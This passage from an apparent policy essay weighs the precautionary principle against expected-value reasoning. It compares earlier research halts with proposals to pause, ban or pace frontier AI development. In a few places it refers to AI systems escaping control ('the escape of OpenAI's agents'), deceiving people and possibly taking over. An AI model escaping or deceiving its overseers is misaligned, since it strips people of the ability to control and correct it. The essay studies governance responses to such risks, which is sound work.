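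It is hard to say what makes an option good enough. If "good enough" means a compromise between the available options, an almost infinite stake will push the compromise towards spending everything. Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard, under which people need not close public services or give up clean drinking water to build colonies around other stars as insurance against extinction. But Munthe admits that nobody has worked out what that standard is.

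The other solution is practical. Munthe proposes setting end and exit points in advance, because people are reluctant to start a vast project with no end in sight, and once they have started one, they keep finding reasons to continue. Setting these points would make people more willing to begin and more able to stop. The exact points can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as they work reasonably well. Munthe considers this slightly more promising than the theoretical solution. For a halt in AI research, this would mean stating at the outset what would end it. A demand for complete certainty would never be met, however much people spent on safety research.

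### The dangers of standing still

When a regulator refuses a new medicine, the patients it was meant for continue as before, and doctors know roughly how many of them the disease will kill. The status quo is harmful, but the harm is familiar and limited. Chemical regulators sometimes face the same situation. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* gives the hypothetical example of paper mills that use harmful chlorine and could switch at no cost to a new bleach that hasn't been extensively studied. A rule that presumes untested chemicals to be harmful would either reject the switch or leave the decision unresolved, even though the mills should probably switch.

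With existential risks, doing nothing can be as dangerous as the threats people want to avoid. Munthe distinguishes existential threats that exist whatever people do, such as a large meteorite, from those that arise from otherwise valuable activities, such as biotechnology. Doing nothing about the first kind means accepting the threat, and removing it would require advanced technology. The technology that made nuclear war possible could also prevent extinction by an asteroid. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a rocket with a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one if astronomers saw it in time.

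Sunstein's paralysis objection also applies to catastrophic risks, which can lie on both sides of a decision. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives more examples. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it. Missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or set off an escalation that leads to one. AI might find cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

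But the risks on the two sides need not be equal. Bostrom estimated that an asteroid or comet at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century, and a larger one would probably be needed to cause extinction. That is far below the 5% chance that AI researchers have typically given for an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are more serious risks, but governments can reduce both without superintelligence, for instance through arms control and better laboratory safety. RAND's researchers also expected AI mainly to amplify such dangers. The risks of the status quo therefore count against a halt only to the extent that advanced AI would reduce them better than the alternatives would.

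### Maxipok and expected value

Many researchers in the field reason by expected value rather than by a precautionary rule, and Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, comes from that tradition. Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, which compares options by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Maxipok instead compares them by their probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

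Suppose, to use invented figures, that going ahead with superintelligence carries a 5% chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 100. A halt carries a 2% chance of extinction from other causes and otherwise leads to a future worth somewhat less. Maximin does not rank the two options, because the worst outcome of both is extinction. Maxipok favours the halt, which has the better chance of an OK outcome. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 = 95, so by expected value the halt is better only if the future after it is worth more than 95 / 0.98, or about 97.

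MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a case in which maxipok gives what they consider the wrong answer. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce the chance to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. The expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. The three rules give the following advice:

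| Decision | Maximin | Maxipok | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt AI or go ahead | No guidance | Halt | Halt if the future after it is worth more than 97 |
| Form a world government | Yes | Yes | No |

Following maxipok also maximizes expected value if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, because then all that matters is which group the real future falls into. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they do, since a permanent dictator, for example, could make the future anything from terrible to excellent. They also see value in delaying advanced AI apart from any effect on extinction risk, because people would have more time to deliberate before making arrangements that may become permanent.

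Phillips-Robins argues for using expected value in practical policy. US agencies normally have to compare the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation, under instructions called Circular A-4. Phillips-Robins would extend this comparison to catastrophic and existential risks, and rejects the precautionary principle as an alternative.

One argument concerns a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions through a serious long-term problem that the trials missed. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug, even if it would save 5,000 people and the expected number harmed is only 50 (0.001% of 5 million). Maximin doesn't help in a pandemic either, because every available policy leaves some chance of the worst case. A looser rule that requires officials to take precautions doesn't specify which ones, or how much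 to spend.

Defenders of precaution can reply that they need the principle only when nobody knows the probabilities. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, explains that the principle was first meant for situations where a full analysis of risks or of costs and benefits was impractical. Phillips-Robins, following Friedman, denies that policymakers are ever in that position, since even deciding to do nothing amounts to a bet on how likely the outcomes are.

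Decision theorists support this with the "Dutch book" argument, which shows that people whose bets break the laws of probability can lose money whatever happens. Someone might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer is sure to lose 20 cents. Unlike a gambler, who can avoid this loss by refusing to bet, a policymaker has to make a decision.

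The implied probabilities may still be poor. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the figure. Phillips-Robins answers that the remedy for bad estimates is to make better ones. That is sound advice where more research can improve the estimates in time, but it may not help much with superintelligence.

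Phillips-Robins also argues that the precautionary principle requires numerical probabilities. If the principle applies only to sufficiently plausible threats, officials must decide how plausible is sufficient, and then they might as well do the full calculation. But people can apply a threshold without a number. Juries convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the law does not define as a percentage. A version of the principle with such a threshold and a proportionate remedy would also allow the heart drug. The example therefore counts against maximin and against versions triggered by any possible harm, but not against every form of precaution.

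Benefit-cost analysis has trouble with extreme events. Many quantities cluster around an average. American men average 5 feet 9 inches tall, and hardly anyone is over 8 feet. Other quantities have "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are much more common than they would be if the quantity varied the way height does. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in a leading index of American share prices was 50.3%. If prices had followed the same pattern as height, it would have been about 16%. Pandemics also have fat tails, and the deadliest account for most of the deaths. An agency that bases its estimates on typical years can therefore badly underestimate the danger.

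The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the tails are fat enough, standard assumptions can make the expected cost of climate change infinite. The analysis would then require society to give up almost all its income to prevent a catastrophe, which is Munthe's black hole again. Analysts can avoid this by putting a finite value on human survival, but the answer then depends heavily on the value they choose. The legal scholar Richard Posner proposed a minimum of $600 trillion. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and removing a 5% chance is worth $30 trillion. Benefit-cost analysis could therefore support an extremely expensive halt, provided the halt removed the risk.

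For these reasons, Phillips-Robins wants agencies to supplement the numbers with a plausible case in words for the proposed action when a result depends on a low probability of an enormous loss. This brings the method closer to a precautionary principle limited to credible catastrophes, since both require some reason other than the size of the stakes to believe in the threat.

### What carries over from environmental policy

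The case for precaution is stronger for existential risks because there may be no chance to correct a mistake. Officials who wait for proof that a pesticide is harmful may lose many bees, but they can still restrict it afterward. If they wait for proof of an existential threat, it may be too late to act. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, the science on AI's existential threat is unsettled enough that international law could, in theory, require precautionary regulation.

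Without a natural unit to assess, the environmental procedure is harder to copy, but the reason for caution remains. If anything, Thoma's problem is a reason to assess AI development as a whole, because the full risk is visible only at that level.

Precautionary regulation of chemicals and drugs is a weaker model for AI research because a halt has its own dangers and no clear end point. The EU procedure lets officials ban a product provisionally while research continues, which works because most products can stay off the market for years without a catastrophe. A halt to AI research could delay protection against other threats, and it might also stop some of the research needed to show when the halt should end.

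Expected value reasoning makes the precautionary principle less important to the case for halting AI research. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of catastrophe already has a reason to consider drastic measures, without any special rule about uncertainty. The principle matters most to people who think nobody can reliably estimate the risk.

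## Earlier halts to research

Scientists and governments have had to decide several times what to do about research whose dangers nobody could reliably estimate. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974, and the US government has twice stopped paying for work that makes viruses more dangerous. Physicists reviewed the safety of particle colliders and went ahead. Many biologists now oppose creating "mirror life", which does not yet exist. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give some idea of what makes a halt possible.

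### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course about a planned experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. She planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how alarmed the course's teacher was. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry cancer-causing genes into people. Berg could not rule this out, and his laboratory postponed the experiment.

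By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and soon afterwards they and John Morrow got frog DNA to multiply in it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

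The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Work could therefore resume with adequate containment before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They had very little data. James Watson, who had signed the letter, by then saw no danger and heckled, saying that nobody could even measure the risks.

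Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference decided, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also required bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits.

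The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in July 1976. Their middle grade of biological containment required that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold the money. It began relaxing the rules in late 1978.

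The fears about recombinant DNA now look groundless. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists have done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. They also learned that genes cross between species in nature. Some people therefore remember Asilomar as a needless disruption, but the disruption was fairly small. It delayed certain experiments by seven months and was followed by a few years of strict rules.

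### Did Asilomar work because scientists policed themselves?

Berg thought the pause on recombinant DNA research worked. The scientists who raised the alarm had the most to lose from restrictions, which made them believable, and reporters could describe the whole argument to the public. The scientists also acted before a permanent opposition had formed. In 2004, Berg doubted that the same method would settle newer disputes, because many of them involve economic self-interest or deep conflicts over values.

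Critics object that the meeting kept the public out. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organizers, ruled out discussion of altering human genes and of military uses. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who controls such research, but did not invite him.

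The Asilomar meeting did not consider biological weapons or the deliberate release of modified organisms, and both turned out to matter. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The deliberate release of modified organisms later caused a long and bitter conflict over genetically modified crops.

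Money was also at stake. In November 1974, four months after the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety talks, and most researchers in the field learned of it only after the meeting. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976 and entered a race to clone the insulin gene. Early in 1977, a rival laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Its scientists discovered the breach in February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for a while before destroying them. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building its insulin gene from synthetic DNA. Companies that used only private money did not have to follow the guidelines.

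Public involvement helped recombinant DNA research last, contrary to what many scientists feared. In the summer of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed a hearing on the research, and a citizens' board then spent months writing rules for it. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* says those rules helped make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. Scheffler (2025) similarly finds that local arguments about the hazards enabled the industry to operate. Berg is probably right that scientists reached agreement quickly by policing themselves, but self-policing worked best while they had little money at stake.

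### Gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries people alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. The danger is that an altered virus might escape and start the kind of pandemic they hope to prevent.

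In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could enhance influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Several accidents at federal laboratories had shown that staff could mishandle dangerous germs, but they did not show that an enhanced virus had ever escaped. The NIH lifted the pause just over three years later, in December 2017, and added an extra stage of review for the riskiest grants, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Funding resumed because officials had a new review procedure, but people still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were.

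COVID-19 made that disagreement much angrier. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a second pause, to last until officials had written a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent" policy (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). When the 120-day deadline passed with no policy, the geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

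The White House approved the policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. It replaces a 2024 system of oversight with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The ban has no end date, although the pause that led to it was supposed to end with better rules. An independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, but the NIH said that potentially dangerous work would stay paused until it had set its own requirements.

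Officials also had to decide what to ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that gain of function, in its broadest sense, covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and that such changes often occur naturally. The new policy therefore lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment.

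Later evidence settled the case of recombinant DNA, but nobody has shown whether gain-of-function research or the ban on it is riskier. Some critics believe such research created the virus behind COVID-19, while Cobb calls that claim mistaken. Infection Control Today reported in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that infectious disease specialists warn the ban could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

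### Particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at very high energies. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Others later feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratories looked for a proof that the colliders were safe and continued building them.

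Their main argument was based on cosmic rays, fast particles from space, some of which hit the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so already. The LHC Safety Assessment Group (2008) estimated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth have already equalled about 100,000 LHC research programmes. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* applies similar reasoning to the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

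The argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a black hole slow enough to stay. According to theory, such a black hole would evaporate at once. In case the theory was wrong, physicists looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Since these stars have survived, any black holes that cosmic rays made in them must grow too slowly to matter. The safety group concluded that any black holes the LHC made would present "no conceivable danger".

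Critics did not claim that the physics was wrong, only that it might be. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) splits the chance of disaster into two parts:

The overall chance of disaster is (chance that the safety argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance that it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed).

One physicist who worked on the LHC's safety spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. That figure belongs in the first part. Suppose that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 (an invented number). The second part is then

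0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 lives, and the first part is too small to affect the answer.

The one in 10,000 estimate may be too low. Experts had already overlooked a significant flaw in the argument for RHIC. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a finding that one in ten articles in two elite journals had flawed statistical results. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, adds that the case for the LHC shifted from a 2003 review that relied on black holes evaporating to a 2008 review that relied on evidence from stars and expressed more certainty than the technical paper behind it.

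A flawed safety argument does not make a collider dangerous, though, and the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is mostly guesswork. The safety group also had more than one argument. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of both being flawed would be 1 in 100 million. The LHC started up in 2008 and has caused no disaster. The criticism is still a good reason to distrust any safety case that concludes that the risk is extremely small. AI developers are in a worse position than the physicists were, because their experiment has no natural equivalent to learn from.

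### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defences.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several leading scientists who now oppose the idea had previously pursued it, and mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits. Individual mirror molecules are more promising. For example, they tend to last longer in the body than natural ones, which could make them useful as drugs.

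The evidence is theoretical, since nobody can safely make a mirror bacterium to study. One immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) thought the warning included too little on how the immune system might respond and on the many existing drugs that might work. Ruslan Medzhitov, who co-wrote the warning, answered that an escape "could be devastating for the entire world".

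In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar again for the fiftieth anniversary, and nearly 100 experts signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks, ECOticias reports. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. A UNESCO bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. Britain's public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse, and one biosecurity expert told The Biologist, in *Danger in the mirror*, that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium.

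The United States adopted a firmer rule in July 2026, when it banned federal funding for certain research, including the creation of mirror organisms, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But the ability to make one is growing. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board found that laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts, including enzymes, BBC Science Focus reports. In November, Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) described a possible way to detect mirror life. Such a test would help after an organism escaped, but it would not reveal a laboratory still assembling the parts.

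### What made a halt possible

The table compares the four cases with AI.

| Research | Number of actors | Commercial value | Ease of detection | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few laboratories, mostly with one funder | Promising, but no industry yet | Low | Better knowledge of the hazards, or containment |
| Gain of function | Specialist laboratories in several countries | Very little | High for public grants, low otherwise | New review rules in 2017; none for the 2026 ban |
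| Colliders | One laboratory for each machine | Very little | Very high | None, because work never stopped |
| Mirror life | Few research groups | Little for organisms, some for molecules | Low until somebody makes an organism | Convincing evidence that it poses no severe risk |
| Frontier AI | A few leading companies and many followers | Very high | High for huge data centres, low for research on methods | In the 2025 superintelligence statement, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

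Research is not necessarily easier to halt because it is easy to detect. The Large Hadron Collider could not have been hidden, but it still went ahead. Everyone observed the pause in recombinant DNA research, even though an experiment needed only an ordinary laboratory. When researchers want to stop, there is little cheating to detect. Detection becomes important once somebody can gain by continuing, as the laboratories racing to clone insulin could.

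The clearest difference between AI and the earlier cases is commercial value. None of the earlier halts took a profitable product off the market, and the rules on recombinant DNA came under the most strain once companies were competing. Cobb concludes that a technology should be debated before it is commercialized, and thinks it is already too late to do much about AI. That goes too far, since governments did eventually ban asbestos, an established industry, though very late. Superintelligence resembles mirror life in that nobody is selling it yet, but companies are approaching it by improving products they already sell, which gives them a strong reason to continue at every step.

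The number of actors is less of an obstacle, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI systems. But these companies have no common funder like the NIH, which could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. They also compete with one another and across borders, so each has reason to fear stopping alone. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement somewhat resembles Berg's letter, but Berg and the other signatories deferred their own experiments at once, whereas the AI developers asked only for help in making a later slowdown possible.

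The conditions for restarting research also differ. In 1975 biologists could resume work because weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories offered protection even if the fears were justified. The escape of OpenAI's agents showed that AI developers have no safeguards as dependable. The condition for superintelligence is closer to the one for mirror life, where proof of safety has to come first. Requiring that proof sacrifices little if hardly anyone wants the product, but for AI it could mean giving up enormous benefits for a long time.

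Berg's group could also describe the work it wanted to stop in two short paragraphs, and any biologist would know whether a planned experiment was covered. AI research has no such obvious boundary, because work that might lead to superintelligence overlaps heavily with work that improves ordinary products.

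## What the proposals would stop, and for how long

None of the main proposals would stop all AI research. Some cover only the training of the most powerful new models, others cover a kind of system that nobody has built yet, and one would also outlaw certain research on algorithms. They also differ in who would be bound by them and what would allow work to resume.

### The six-month pause of 2023

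The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

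Developers and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research would continue, and the signatories wanted more of it to go into making existing systems safe and reliable. They also said that the more a system might affect the world, the more confident people should be in its safety before anyone builds it.

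Six months was little time to meet the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody explained what would happen if the protocols were unfinished by then. The laboratories kept training more powerful models, so the question never arose.

### Bans on superintelligence

The ban in the institute's October 2025 statement has no fixed term and would last until there is scientific consensus and public support, so it is strictly speaking a moratorium. The threshold is much higher than in 2023, since companies could keep improving their models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. The signatories did not settle who would enforce the ban or how anyone would recognize a consensus. Only the first condition concerns danger, so even if experts agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it on the principle that nobody should impose a risk on people who have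 not consented.

By September 2026 the institute was asking for more. In *Statement*, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, and for licences that would require companies to guarantee that a system is safe before developing it. Even medicines regulators let companies develop a drug before showing that it is safe.

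A bill in the US Congress would impose two halts, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban any person or organization from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, as Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

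The sponsors define superintelligence much more broadly than most people do. Their definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Leading models already outperform most people at mathematics, programming and many kinds of writing, so a court might find that the permanent ban covers products on sale today. The temporary halt would then matter little, because the ban would still prohibit many of the systems the halt was meant to allow later.

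The temporary halt would end once the agency was ready, whether or not anyone had learned more about the danger. The first US pause in gain-of-function funding ended in much the same way. The bill is not law, and although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it, Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026.

### A treaty that would limit research itself

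The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Its draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. The coalition would impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

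The treaty would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let anyone carry out smaller ones. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and too high a limit could be disastrous.

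Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years, to reach the limit.

Limits on computing power would weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would look for violations partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Of the proposals, this comes closest to a literal halt in AI research, since a scientist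 could break the law by working on an algorithm without training a large model. Scher and colleagues call the restrictions narrowly targeted but expect they may have to expand.

They acknowledge that under this precaution the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and some governments might abuse the controls. They also concede that the political will does not exist. According to Aguirre, 22 countries declared at the United Nations in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

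### Slowing without stopping

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks that when a pause ended, progress would resume from a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

The best-known proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such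 agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His reasons for slowing down are AI's growing role in building its successors and the escape of OpenAI's agents.

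This is a fair point about alignment experiments, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to set up new regulators, independent audits and tracking of large pools of computing power, none of which required a more capable model. If governments had started then, some of the oversight needed to pace AI development might already exist.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would benefit the leader. But his proposals would also put outsiders inside his own company and let the government block its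 models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation but still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under these principles, the government could block the release, or even the training, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which is in effect a conditional halt. A "speed limit" would also stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei says was not a response to any particular incident.

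The AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer slowdown, has roughly estimated how much delay these proposals would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime, though this figure is probably a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

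Häggström, the mathematician who debated Munthe, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 is not enough and that the driver has to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written after the November essay, revised Amodei's proposed speed to 85. The comparison works only if the fog stays as thick. Amodei expects safety research to improve visibility, and the main disagreement is over whether a few months can do that.

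### Four ways to slow down

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, turn pacing into rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The figures are examples:

| Option | Rule | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No improvement in frontier capabilities, including those of unreleased models | Only a stopgap until other rules are ready |
| Minimum shares | 70% of computing power for serving customers, 25% for safety research that companies publish | Computing power is an imperfect measure of risk |
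| Lag | Companies may use a model for AI research only nine months after its training ends | A model's age is also an imperfect measure |
| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Estimates are subjective, and a government could abuse them |

The options would be introduced roughly in this order, with a choice between minimum shares and a lag. The minimum shares would leave companies at most 5% of their computing power for improving capabilities. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so anything useful to rivals would become public.

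The risk cap limits the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. One per cent a month sounds strict, but over a year it adds up to

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11,

or 11%, and over five years to about 45%. If each company had its own allowance, the total would be higher still. Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run risk cap the ideal system because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But it depends on risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably, and Lifland now prefers direct limits on computing power for the time being.

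The group's newer and simpler plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap capabilities research at 15% of each company's computing power. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

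In December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced a similar bill in California, SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power used for frontier AI research and delay the use of new models in that research from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

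### Companies' promises to stop

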